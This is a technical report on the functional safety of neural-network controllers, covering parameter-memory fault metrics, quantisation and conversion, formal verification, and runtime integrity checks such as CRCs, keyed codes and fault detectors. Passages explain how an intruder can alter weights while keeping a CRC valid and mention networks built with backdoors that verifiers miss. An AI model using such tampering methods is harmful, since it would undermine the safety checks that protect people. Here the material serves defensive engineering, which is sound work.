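The single-point fault metric is roughly the share of hardware failures that are either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. For the parameter memory alone, it is 1 − d × (1 − c), which is exactly 99% in the example. Both targets apply to all the hardware behind a safety goal, including sensors, power supply and actuators, so memory that contributes 1.9 FIT uses almost a fifth of the 10 FIT allowed for ASIL D. The checks would need about 99.5% coverage to reduce this to 1 FIT.

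The Chinese project's limit of one failure in 10,000 hours equals 100,000 FIT, which is 10,000 times the ASIL D figure. The two figures probably measure different things, since a driving system can fail in many ways unrelated to broken hardware. A limit that loose would give manufacturers almost no reason to protect parameter memory.

Larger networks need much higher coverage to stay within the budget. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters needs 16,000 megabits, so at the same rate it would need 99.94% coverage to reach 10 FIT. Storing OpenPilot's weights in 8 bits would cut the raw rate to about 46 FIT, but would probably also change the dangerous fraction.

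### Measured error rates

The illustrative rate of 1 FIT per megabit is the least reliable number in the calculation, and measured rates differ enormously. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit in the working memory of Google's servers. At those rates, 186 megabits would have 4.6 to 13 million FIT, or an error every 77 to 215 hours.

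This figure counts every error, and one broken cell can cause thousands. In the same study, a little over 8% of memory modules had any errors in a given year, which is about 1.1 FIT per megabit if a module holds one gigabyte. Counting affected modules is more relevant to a controller, because a weight that is wrong all day is a single failure. The illustrative rate is therefore not unreasonable for this kind of memory, though the data come from old servers in data centres, and a car's computer gets hotter and vibrates.

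Older types of unprotected static memory cells inside processors commonly have an error rate of roughly 1,000 FIT per megabit. At that rate, OpenPilot's weights would have a raw error rate of 186,000 FIT, and 99% coverage would leave 1,860 FIT. Getting below 10 FIT would require coverage of about 99.995%. The error rate also rises with altitude, because the particles that cause most of these errors are a few hundred times as common at airliner cruising altitude as at sea level.

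Multiplying by size works for faults in single cells, but a failed address line or chip can damage the parameters however little space they occupy. Error-correcting memory does not guarantee 99% coverage either. If multi-bit faults are as common as single-bit ones, as the field data in *Aspis* suggest for DDR4, correcting single flips handles only half the faults. Coverage of the other half depends on how many of them the memory detects and whether the software responds in time.

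### Should an assessor accept a dangerous fraction below 1?

Most faults in a large network do no visible harm, so a manufacturer might ask the assessor to accept a much smaller d. In the OpenPilot experiments, 2.6% of random faults led to a hazard, though with 1,000 tests the true share could plausibly be as high as 3.8%. At 3.8%, the raw rate of 186 FIT becomes about 7 FIT of dangerous failures without any memory check.

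Treating some bit flips in a network's parameters as safe has a precedent in IEC 61508, which divides hardware failures into safe and dangerous ones. When a component is too complex to analyse fully, engineers commonly assume that half of its failures are safe. Measuring the effects of flips is arguably better than relying on that assumption. Counting every flip as dangerous overstates the risk, perhaps by a factor of 40, and could lead a manufacturer to spend money on memory when it would do more good elsewhere.

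The 2.6% is less well supported than it looks, however. Another 21.4% of the drives ended with a hand-over to the driver. If these would all have been accidents with an inattentive driver, d is 24% and the rate is about 45 FIT. Each drive was also short and on one kind of road, whereas a wrong weight stays in memory until the next restart and could cause an accident an hour later, when the car makes its first left turn.

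The type of fault used to measure a dangerous fraction also has to match the type of fault the fraction is applied to. A fraction measured by flipping two bits in one weight is weak evidence about single bit flips or a failing row of memory.

On balance, an assessor should insist on d = 1 for stored parameters. Memory checks work equally well whatever the weights mean, and in the 186-FIT example they meet the target even with d = 1. Without the checks, even a d of 2.6% would give the memory a single-point fault metric of 97.4%, short of the 99% for ASIL D.

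The argument for a smaller d is stronger for registers and multipliers, where faults are harder to detect. An assessor could reasonably accept fault-injection evidence there if it covers the exact network version and the right type of fault. The calculation should use the upper confidence limit instead of the measured average, and hand-overs should count as dangerous unless the manufacturer has evidence that drivers respond in time. The number of tests is manageable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of faults are dangerous, a manufacturer needs 299 random tests without a dangerous result, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. It needs that many tests for each set of driving conditions the claim covers.

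## Is the network that runs the one that was assessed?

Engineers usually convert a trained network for the chip that will run it, and some conversion steps deliberately change the parameters. The identity claim θ′ = θ* is then literally false in every machine, even if no bit has flipped and nobody has installed the wrong file. The manufacturer has to decide which form of the network counts as θ* and which evidence about one form still applies to the next.

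A file hash solves only part of this problem. A hash is a short value computed from a file, like a CRC, but designed so that it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same value. A matching hash therefore shows that the file has not changed since the hash was calculated. Converting the network produces a new file with a new hash, and the old hash can't be used to check whether the conversion was correct.

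### One weight on its way to the device

Suppose training produces a weight of 0.274.

| Step | The weight afterwards | What the step can change | What an earlier hash leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to an exchange format | 0.274 | how the file describes each operation | whether the new file describes the same computation |
| Simplification of the graph | 0.137 | the number of layers and parameters | whether the merged values are right |
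| Quantisation | 14, with a scale of 0.01 | nearly every parameter | whether the rounded network is accurate enough |
| Compilation | 14, perhaps in a new position | the order of the arithmetic, the layout in memory | whether the program computes what the file describes |
| Loading | 14, in working memory | nothing, if it goes well | whether the working copy is intact |

Developers often export networks to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that many tools can read. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as largely manual and unverified. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence, and refers the reader to separate software for some other operations. Two programs could therefore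 read the same file, with the same hash, and produce different outputs.

A working group in the ONNX community is preparing a profile of the format for safety-related systems. In early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues called this effort "still embryonic". Until the profile is finished, a manufacturer has to define what the file means another way, for example by specifying the exact version of the program that runs it.

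Simplification merges layers. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the output of the previous layer by constants that no longer change after training. If the rescaling multiplies by 2 and divides by 4, a tool can remove the batch normalisation layer and replace a weight of 0.274 in the previous layer with 0.274 × 2/4 = 0.137. The merged network computes almost exactly the same function, but an assessor who compared the two files number by number would find differences in every merged layer.

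Quantisation then divides 0.137 by the scale, gets 13.7 and stores 14. From here on, the chip calculates with 0.14.

Compilation turns the network into instructions for a particular chip, and the order of those instructions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the format cannot represent the extra 1 in such a large number, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. ONNX does not specify this order. Some software also selects a convolution method while it runs, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the selection on graphics processors varied unpredictably. The same parameters can then give slightly different outputs on the same device. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the ordering problem as long as no sum overflows.

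dSPACE, a company that sells development tools to carmakers, describes two ways to run a network on a vehicle's control unit. An interpreter reads the network from a file, or a code generator translates it into C code. An engineer can replace an interpreted file quickly, which is convenient but probably also makes it easier to install the wrong one. In generated code, the weights can become constants in the program, and the checks that protect the program then protect them too. dSPACE recommends generated code because it needs less memory and has more predictable timing.

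Some code generators are certified for use under ISO 26262. This certification, a form of tool qualification, supports the claim that the C code computes what the input file describes. It does not show that the earlier export was correct or that the rounded weights are accurate enough.

### Exact replication and approximation

A conversion is an exact replication if, for every input in the intended use, the new network gives the same outputs as the assessed one within a stated numerical tolerance. The safety argument must already allow for that tolerance. Merging layers usually meets this condition. If the outputs differ by more than that, or nobody has shown that they don't, the converted network is an approximation and needs new evidence.

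The motor drive from Infineon and the Fraunhofer institute, which tolerated errors of 3 degrees in the rotor angle, provides a margin for an invented example. Suppose tests of the original network found errors of up to 2 degrees, leaving 1 degree for the conversion. The weight of 0.137 multiplies an input of 2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 10 to give its share of the angle:

- before rounding: 0.137 × 2 × 10 = 2.74 degrees
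- after rounding: 0.14 × 2 × 10 = 2.80 degrees

The error of 0.06 degrees fits easily within the remaining 1 degree. But rounding can move a weight by up to 0.005, which changes the output by up to 0.1 degrees. If 100 weights like this one all had the largest error in the same direction, the angle would be wrong by 10 degrees. If the errors went up or down at random, the typical total would be about 0.6 degrees. The rounded network would then often stay within 1 degree, but this calculation does not guarantee it, so the manufacturer has to test or analyse the rounded network itself.

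A small error matters more when a network chooses between options. If "brake" scores 0.501 and "continue" scores 0.499, lowering the first score by 0.003 reverses the decision. For such a network, the manufacturer has to show that the decisions stay the same, not just that the scores stay within a tolerance.

The usual check is a back-to-back test, in which engineers give the assessed network and the deployed one the same inputs and compare the outputs. dSPACE recommends this test after optimisation or quantisation, before tests on the control unit. The test covers only the inputs the engineers try. A proof could cover a whole range of inputs, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard file formats for such proofs can refer to only one network at a time. Engineers can get around this by joining the two networks into one that outputs the difference between their outputs.

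The safest choice is to treat the final, compiled network as θ* and run it on the target device for the decisive tests. The manufacturer can then compute the reference hash from that file and sign it. Loading is the only step left after the assessment. But a new chip or compiler version produces a new θ*, so the manufacturer has to repeat at least the back-to-back tests and reconsider the rest of the evidence.

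### Aviation guidance on converted networks

EASA's guidance for aviation distinguishes the trained network from the converted one. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. A project published by EASA extended the V into a W for machine learning. Developers train a network and verify it, then implement it for the target device and verify it again as the "inference model", the form that runs in service. EASA accordingly lists "trained model implementation" and "inference model verification" as separate steps after verification of the learning process.

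These steps are not yet binding rules. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2), and EASA is basing regulation on the guidance's second issue. The first proposal, published in November 2025, set out a general framework (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt that framework to the separate fields of aviation. EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

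The matching industry standard is called both ARP6983 and ED-324 because SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are writing it together. Slides on a 2025 draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), define a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, all of which developers have to assess as a single item. This would bring preprocessing constants into the assessment, so a network running with the average temperature from another version would no longer match the assessed item.

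The data processing deserves attention because a study cited by Cordeiro and colleagues found a 6% difference in accuracy across platforms when it included camera noise and image processing as well as the network.

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, which either qualifies as correct or does not. They treat failures of the supporting hardware, including memory, as ordinary random hardware failures. The motor-drive engineers divided the work the same way for road vehicles.

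The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C on a scale where A is the strictest. A network that moved an airliner's elevators would normally need level A, so this issue would not apply to it. It also excludes information security. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. According to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, the standard is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents will follow in 2027.

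### What a proof about a control loop covers

Testing the final network still leaves some inputs untested. Formal verification can cover them, but the proof applies only to the mathematical model the engineer gave the tool.

Fink and colleagues distinguish properties of one calculation, such as "the valve command is never above 80%", from properties of the whole loop. A limit on the plant's temperature usually depends on the loop, so to prove it the engineer also needs a model of the plant, and the proof is only as good as that model.

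One approach calculates every state that the loop could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Tools usually calculate a range that is somewhat too wide, so that they don't miss any reachable state. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that this excess grows in a loop because each range is the starting point for the next.

For example, when both weights in the two-weight controller are 0.5, one step reduces an error between 4 and 8 to an error between 2 and 4. A crude tool calculates the range of commands separately and also gets 2 to 4. It then subtracts the largest command from the smallest error and the smallest command from the largest error, which gives a range of 0 to 6. After three steps the tool's range is −6 to 7.5, while the true range is 0.5 to 1. The tool therefore could not prove that the controller works, even though it does.

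An engineer can also prove that the loop is safe without calculating every step, by finding a quantity that shows it is getting safer. In this controller, that quantity could be the size of the error. Each step halves the error, so an error that starts below 8 always stays below 8. Fink and colleagues call constructing such proofs for large networks an active research challenge.

Most leading tools assume ideal arithmetic, in which numbers have unlimited precision. For example, a network might contain the calculation ((x + 10⁸) − 10⁸) − x. In ideal arithmetic this is 0 for every x, so a tool can prove that it is harmless. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives −1 when x is 1, and a later layer could multiply that by a million. Cordeiro and colleagues cite two studies of this weakness. Jia and Rinard found inputs that broke a proven property once the computer rounded its results, and Zombori and colleagues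 built networks with backdoors that a tool cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Tools also sometimes report an input as dangerous when it is harmless on the real device.

A proof in ideal arithmetic can still apply to the device if the engineer can bound the rounding error and allow a margin for it. If the proof shows that the temperature stays below 58°C, and rounding can change it by at most 1°C over the whole run, the temperature stays below 59°C on the device. The bound has to account for feedback, which carries errors from one step to the next. In the two-weight controller, a rounding error of at most d at every step adds up to less than 2d, because each step halves what remains of the earlier errors. In a loop that corrects errors more slowly, the total would be larger.

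The verification tools can have bugs too. Marabou, one of the leading tools, can write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. That checker uses rounded arithmetic, but researchers have also built a slower one that uses exact arithmetic.

### CERN's cooling towers

CERN has tried several of these methods on a network meant to control cooling towers for the Large Hadron Collider. The network imitates a model predictive controller that is hard to run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the standard industrial control computer, because it needs so much memory and computing. The network uses three temperatures to choose a fan speed and one of three modes: ventilation with the fan, showering without it, or bypassing the tower.

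In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked a preliminary version of the network with four hidden layers of eight units each.

| Method | What it examined | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCverif | the PLC code | from 11 seconds to an average of 1.7 hours, depending on the property | too slow for much larger networks |
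| Z3, a general logic solver | a separate encoding of the network | about 8 to 47 minutes | could not check for numerical overflow |
| nnenum, a network verifier | a translation into ONNX | under 1 second | one output at a time, and no final softmax step |
| exhaustive testing | 273,921 combinations of inputs | 288 seconds for all properties | practical only for a few inputs in coarse steps |

The fastest tool, nnenum, checked the version of the network that differed most from the one on the PLC. To use it, the team translated the weights from the PLC code by hand, removed the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two. The translation also used different number types from the PLC. Any proof from nnenum therefore applies only to the translation, and extending it to the PLC requires a separate argument.

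Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend replaying the tool's counterexamples, the inputs that break a property, on a PLC simulator. This works well when the tool finds faults, but otherwise there is nothing to replay. PLCverif avoids the translation by analysing the code itself. Fink and colleagues note that this can expose bugs introduced by a conversion, but they also report that it does not suit deep networks.

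In ventilation mode, the fan should run at between 60% and 100% of its full speed, but the checks found temperatures at which the network set it outside this range. A run on Siemens's PLC simulator confirmed this fault. The checks also found a case in which all the temperatures were high enough to require ventilation but the network selected another mode.

According to the results table for the fan-speed check, nnenum could not check this rule, but according to the text, it found the counterexample. The printed PLCverif version of the rule also seems to lack a "NOT". As written, it would require the network to break the rule all the time, so any correct output would count as a counterexample. This may be only a misprint, but the simulator run is the better evidence.

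Exhaustive testing took only 288 seconds because the team limited the temperatures to one decimal place and a narrow range. A fourth input with 100 possible values would raise the time to 8 hours, and another such input would raise it to 33 days.

All these properties concern the network's outputs. The team left proofs about the closed-loop water temperature for future work. The network was not yet in service when engineers presented the case in CERN's *BE ICS activities*.

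### Proofs for a whole range of parameter values

A proof can also cover many networks at once. If each weight in the two-weight controller is anywhere from 0.4 to 1, the next error is between 0 and 0.6 times the present one, so the error shrinks by at least 40% at every step. This proves S(θ) for every pair of weights in that range. The proof covers rounding and 24 of the 32 possible single-bit flips in a. It does not apply to the other eight flips, because they move a out of the range.

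Such proofs are much harder for larger networks. If the weight is known to be 0.14 and only the input x is unknown, existing tools can easily handle the product 0.14x. If the weight w is also unknown, the product wx contains two unknowns, and a second layer adds a third unknown to the product.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, works out how hard this makes the problem. Let W be the set of permitted parameter values and A the set of permitted inputs. Wurm separates two questions:

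- Is there a harmful fault, meaning some θ in W and some x in A for which the output is unsafe?
- Are all permitted values safe, meaning that the output is safe for every θ in W and every x in A?

If every output is either safe or unsafe, a "yes" to one question is a "no" to the other, but the two answers need different evidence. One set of weights and one input are enough to show that a harmful fault exists, while showing that all values are safe requires an argument about every combination of weights and input.

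| Question | Parameters | Network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all inputs safe? | fixed | only multiplies and adds | P |
| Are all inputs safe? | fixed | ReLU | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a harmful fault? | uncertain | either type | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Are all permitted values safe? | uncertain | ReLU | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Are all permitted values safe? | uncertain | only multiplies and adds | exact difficulty unknown |

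P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with their size. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. No known method solves co-NP-complete problems quickly in every case. ∃ℝ contains the problems that can be restated as whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and ∀ℝ contains those that can be restated as whether it has none. The hardest problems in ∃ℝ are at least as hard as any in NP, the counterpart of co-NP, and researchers generally expect them to be harder.

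For the first type of network, the problem is easy when the parameters are fixed, but uncertainty in the parameters is enough to make it ∃ℝ-complete. Tighter tolerances do not make it easier in general, because Wurm proves ∃ℝ-completeness even for parameter ranges that shrink as the network grows.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular controller may still be easy to verify; the two-weight proof above took only three lines. But the results do mean that toolmakers cannot simply add the weights as unknowns to today's exact tools, which rely on linear equations. Other methods remain, such as calculating with ranges of weights and splitting those ranges when the result is too imprecise. Sound versions of these methods never classify an unsafe network as safe, but they may fail to reach an answer.

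The theorem also fits some causes of changed parameters better than others. It lets many parameters vary at once, as in analog chips, where every stored weight is slightly inexact. The proof relies on some parameters being used in two places in the network, as they are in convolutional networks. It is still unknown how hard the problem is when only one parameter is uncertain. Quantisation does not create such uncertainty, because the engineer knows that the weight is now exactly 0.14 and can verify the rounded network like any other.

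Single-bit flips, by contrast, can all be listed. CERN's preliminary network has roughly 280 weights and biases, or about 9,000 bits at 32 bits each. Repeating the 288-second exhaustive test for each flip would take one computer about 30 days, and several computers could share the work. For a controller this small, a manufacturer could find all the single-bit faults that break a tested property.

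OpenPilot's network is far too large for this, and nobody could test even the undamaged network on every camera image. Wurm notes that engineers currently handle such faults with redundancy and error-correcting codes in the parameter memory rather than verification. This is the sensible priority for large networks, because checking that a weight has not changed takes far less work than proving that the controller would be safe with any other value.

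## How can a running controller check its parameters in time?

Checking that the weights haven't changed is easier than proving the network safe, but a controller has to do it repeatedly while it steers a car or runs a machine. The driving experiments of Zhao and colleagues give an idea of the deadline. Their fastest type of fault, which pushed OpenPilot to the right, led to a hazard after 1.32 seconds, probably on average, so some drives would have allowed less time. In the smaller test of a newer OpenPilot version, one of 40 drives with flipped sign bits led to a hazard after 0.79 seconds. The researchers timed these faults for dangerous moments, so most faults would leave more time.

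### Scanning the stored parameters

The simplest check is a program that runs a CRC check on one block of parameter memory after another and then starts again. OpenPilot's 5,811,616 weights take up 23.2 MB. At three illustrative reading speeds, the timing is:

| Reading speed | One full scan | Distance covered at 35 mph | Time left before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 23 ms | 0.4 m | 1.30 s |
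| 50 MB/s | 0.46 s | 7 m | 0.86 s |
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 s | 36 m | none |

A fast processor with built-in CRC instructions can probably reach the highest speed. A small processor, or one that scans only when idle, may be closer to the other two speeds.

The table gives the longest wait, which occurs when a bit flips just behind the scan and is not checked again for nearly a full cycle. The scan finds a flip just ahead of it almost immediately. With a single CRC for the whole memory, the wait can be twice as long, because if a bit flips just behind the scan at the start of a cycle, that cycle's CRC still matches and the mismatch appears only at the end of the next one. At 50 MB/s this could take 0.93 seconds. A separate CRC for every few kilobytes avoids the extra delay.

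The controller also needs time to react. If the parameters have size M, the hazard comes after T seconds and the reaction takes R seconds, the scan needs a speed of at least

M / (T − R)

OpenPilot's weights must be scanned at 28 MB/s if the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and at 73 MB/s if it is 1 second. If it is 1.32 seconds or longer, no scan is fast enough. People often need longer than that to take over, so this probably rules out relying on the driver for this type of fault.

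Larger networks are harder to scan in time. A billion 16-bit parameters take up 2 GB, so one scan at 1 GB/s lasts 2 seconds, and the scan competes with the network for access to memory. A slow process plant may need only one scan a minute. Where faster checks are needed, engineers could scan the most important weights more often. If a tenth of the weights get half the scanning time, the time between scans falls to a fifth for those weights and rises to 1.8 times for the rest. But this requires a ranking of the weights that holds for every kind of fault.

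Comparing two complete copies of the weights means reading twice as much data, and each copy still needs its own CRC to show which one is correct.

A scan of main memory misses arithmetic errors and corrupted weights in a graphics processor's cache, because the weights in main memory are still correct. The processor running the scan can also miss corruption in main memory if it reads an older, correct value from its own cache, so engineers have to make the scan bypass that cache.

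### Deliberate changes

An intruder can defeat a plain CRC check by overwriting the stored CRC or, if the CRC is in read-only memory, by changing the weights in a way that leaves the CRC the same. Flipping a given set of bits always changes the CRC in the same way, whatever the other bits contain. The intruder can therefore flip the bits that do the damage and then look for harmless bits whose flips cancel the change. The lowest bits of OpenPilot's weights form about 17 trillion pairs, while a 32-bit CRC has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so two or three extra flips would usually be enough.

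A cryptographic hash removes this weakness, but anyone can calculate the hash of a new file, so the reference hash has to be stored where the intruder can't overwrite it.

A keyed code also uses a secret key in the calculation. Without the key, an intruder can't calculate the right code for altered weights, and a random guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Hashes and keyed codes detect accidental changes too, but they usually take more computing than a CRC, so they may slow the scan.

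A keyed code does not protect the parameters if an intruder obtains the key or replaces the program that checks the code. An old version of the network with its own valid code will pass too, unless the code covers a version number that the controller also checks.

### Checking each block just before use

A background scan leaves a gap between a fault and its discovery. Troia, Pisasale and Mondello, in *Artificial neural network integrity verification* (US patent 11,914,373), describe a way to close this gap by checking each part of the network when the controller needs it. An earlier patent from 2022 with the same title gives the steps:

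1. The control unit receives sensor data and works out which part of the network they need.
2. It reads that part's weights and biases from memory, along with a stored code.
3. A separate safety controller calculates the code again from the weights.
4. If the codes match, the network uses the weights. If they differ, the safety controller warns the main controller, which decides what to do.

The code is a hash, with or without a secret key. A patent describes a design and is not evidence of how well it works. The method closes the gap between checking and using the weights only if the network calculates with the same copy that the safety controller checked. If the AI processor fetches the weights from memory again, a bit may have flipped since the check.

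Checking before every use also requires reading much more data. At an assumed 36 outputs a second, OpenPilot's weights would need checking at 837 MB/s, about 30 times the speed of a background scan that allows half a second for the reaction. Special hardware can do some of this checking. *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* describes a chip with built-in lightweight cryptographic checks for errors that an attacker causes by disturbing the chip's clock or aiming electromagnetic pulses at it.

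Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, measured how much protecting the weights in software slowed the neural network of a small mobile robot. The network used three distance sensors and had five units in its middle layer. With 32-bit weights, an error-correcting code increased the time for one calculation from 2.6 milliseconds to between 13 and 14. With 8-bit weights, the time rose from 2.9 milliseconds to about 3.6. Even the fivefold slowdown did not matter on this robot, because its mechanical parts took about 750 milliseconds to respond. The same slowdown would matter in a car whose network already uses most of a 28-millisecond cycle.

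The researchers flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time and in groups of up to eight neighbouring bits. With the codes, single flips and flips of two neighbouring bits caused no output errors above 5%, except in an 8-bit version that protected only the top four bits of each weight. Larger groups could still cause errors above 5%.

### Building the check into the weights

Most codes need extra memory, but the weights themselves can also carry a check. Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, adjust a trained network so that its weights satisfy certain equations. One of these makes the last row of weights in a layer the negative of the sum of the other rows. A layer with two inputs and three outputs might have these weights:

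- output 1: 1 and 2
- output 2: 3 and −1
- output 3: −4 and −1

If the inputs are 2 and 1, the outputs are 4, 5 and −9, which add up to zero. If the weight 3 changes to 5, the second output becomes 9 and the sum becomes 4. The check is fast because the controller only has to add up the outputs before the ReLU step. It catches faulty arithmetic as well as wrong weights, but it misses changes that cancel each other, such as +2 and −2 in the same column.

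To find the wrong weights, the controller uses hundreds of additional random equations. It looks for the smallest total change to the weights that makes all the equations true again. Lu and colleagues tested this on one layer in each of two image classifiers. The layer for recognising handwritten digits had 200,704 weights, and the layer for classifying small photographs had 5,120. Accuracy stayed nearly the same with up to 210 wrong weights.

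These results are promising, but the method is far from ready for a controller. Lu and colleagues give no running times, and they acknowledge that the correction can need more computing than conventional codes. The errors in their tests were random numbers with a typical size of 2, whereas a bit flip can change a weight by a tiny fraction or by 10³⁸. The method adds no weights to the network, but the controller has to store the equations or generate them again. For the layer with 5,120 weights, 500 equations contain 2.56 million numbers, although several layers can share them. Because of rounding, the outputs rarely add up to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss small changes to the weights.

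Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, store the check bits of an error-correcting code in the lowest bits of weights that have little influence. They first flip bits in each layer to find the most sensitive layers, then use the code to protect the top three to five bits of the weights in those layers. A secret key determines how the check bits are written into the other weights and which weights share a code word. An attacker who flips bits in neighbouring weights therefore damages many code words slightly instead of overwhelming one. The strongest version uses 88 check bits for every 48 protected bits and can correct up to 12 errors in a code word.

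The tests covered ten image networks and ten language models. In one image classifier, ResNet-18, accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.1% when 12% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong. When an attacker flipped 500 chosen bits, accuracy dropped to 10.1%, and the correction raised it to 94.9%. For the same type of network on a larger image collection, accuracy stayed at 1.5% after correction. The code had repaired every protected weight, but it covered only 10% of the network, and the attack had also damaged the rest.

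In a network of OpenPilot's size, an error rate of 12% would mean about 22 million wrong bits. A rate that high is relevant mainly to chips running at very low voltage. The main tests also assumed that the weights carrying the check bits were undamaged. When errors affected those weights too, ResNet-18 was 89.3% accurate at the 12% error rate.

A simpler hardware version is more useful for a controller with a tight deadline. It checks 16 weights at a time as they move from memory to the processor. In a simulated chip design, it detected every single-bit flip, added 0.41% to the chip's area and did not delay the calculation. It reports errors but does not correct them.

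The secret key in this hardware version gives weaker protection than a true keyed code because it only covers the check bits with a fixed mask, and those bits still change as predictably as a CRC. An intruder can pass the check by flipping as few as five suitable bits in a block, including check bits, because the mask then cancels out. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the key gives a cryptographic guarantee.

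### Watching the network's internal values

*BARE-AI*, also from Rahaman and colleagues, does not compare weights with a reference while the network runs. Counters on the chip measure statistics such as the average of each layer's outputs and the share of them that are zero. A small classifier compares these statistics with the normal pattern. In tests on image and language networks, the results depended strongly on which bit had flipped:

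| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The system needed less than 3% more energy, less than 4% more chip area and about 10% more time per calculation. With only 20 counters, the extra time fell to about 6% and the detection accuracy was 93.6%. But the detection results come from a large classifier running in software, while the hardware overheads are for a much smaller one designed for the chip, which may not detect faults as well.

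False alarms are a serious problem for this kind of check. For a single random flip, *BARE-AI* had a detection accuracy of 91.3% and a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. If that rate applied to every output, a controller that runs 36 times a second would raise about three false alarms every two seconds. At the illustrative failure rate of 186 FIT, a real fault in OpenPilot's weights would occur about once in 5.4 million hours, so almost every alarm would be false. Combining several readings would reduce false alarms but delay detection. Harmless changes in the surroundings, such as the first snow of winter, might also trigger alarms, and Rahaman and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

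Statistics could still help a controller choose where to scan next. *BARE-AI* identifies the layers with the most unusual values, so the controller could check the CRCs for those layers first. A CRC mismatch would then confirm the fault, and a false alarm would waste only a little scanning time.

### Is a repaired network still the certified one?

*BARE-AI* also includes a repair method. It finds the weights in a suspicious layer that are unusually far from the layer's average and sets them to that average. This requires only two stored numbers per layer, the average and the spread. A weight that changed from 0.5 to 1.7×10³⁸ might become 0.01, which is still wrong but much less dangerous.

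The method can also damage correct weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the limit is three standard deviations, about 270 correct weights in a layer of 100,000 lie outside that limit, and the repair would change all of them. The method also has trouble detecting sign flips, because 0.3 and −0.3 are equally far from an average of zero.

*BARE-AI* reports inconsistent accuracies after repair. In one test, sign flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%. One table gives the accuracy after repair as 94.1%, while another gives 46.9%. The lower figure is more believable, because 94.1% is higher than the undamaged network's accuracy. The two tables disagree in the same way about another image network, ViT-B.

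A network repaired in this way still has parameters θ′ that differ from the certified parameters θ*, so the safety evidence for θ* does not cover it, even if it performs well on ordinary images. A car might still benefit from such a repair for the few seconds it needs to reach a safe state. To rely on the repair, the manufacturer would have to show that networks repaired after many different faults are safe enough for this limited use.

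Error-correcting codes can restore the exact bits, but not every correction method does. *SANAI*'s software version restores only the top bits of the weights in protected layers. If the top four bits of an 8-bit weight are protected, a flip in one of the other four can leave the weight wrong by up to 8 steps out of 256. Lu and colleagues' method calculates decimal numbers, which may not round to exactly the original bits.

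A hash can be used to check the result of any repair method. If the repaired parameters have the certified hash, the repair has restored the certified network. Otherwise, the controller needs to reload a clean copy or treat the repaired network as a different one. The manufacturer also has to certify the network after adding equations or check bits, because both methods change the weights before the controller enters service.

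### Test inputs with known outputs

A controller can also check its parameters indirectly by testing the network's outputs. The manufacturer runs the certified network on a few fixed inputs and stores the outputs. In service, the controller runs the same inputs at intervals and compares the results with the stored outputs. This tests the weights, the program, the arithmetic and any caches in between, all at once.

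The main weakness of test inputs is that they can miss a wrong weight. In the two-weight controller, u = a·ReLU(e) − b·ReLU(−e), with both weights at 0.5, a test input of 1 should give 0.5. If the sign of a flips, the output is −0.5 and the test detects the error. A test input of −1 would miss it because that input uses only b. A larger network needs many test inputs to exercise all its units and branches, and even then a wrong weight may have too little effect to change the test output.

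Each test takes as much computing as a normal output. Suppose a controller runs 36 times a second and needs ten test inputs. Running all ten within 0.82 seconds would use about a third of its capacity and leave half a second to react before the 1.32-second hazard. Running one test a second would use only 3%, but the full set would take ten seconds.

A network with memory, such as one that keeps a running sum of errors, needs its memory saved before each test and restored afterwards, or the test disturbs the machine. Fixed test inputs are also unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

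### Limits on values inside the network

In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) describe Ranger, a method that limits the values passing between layers. They ran each network on part of its training data and recorded each layer's largest and smallest outputs. Ranger then restricts later values to that range. In one example, a fault changed a predicted steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and with Ranger the result was 156.91 degrees.

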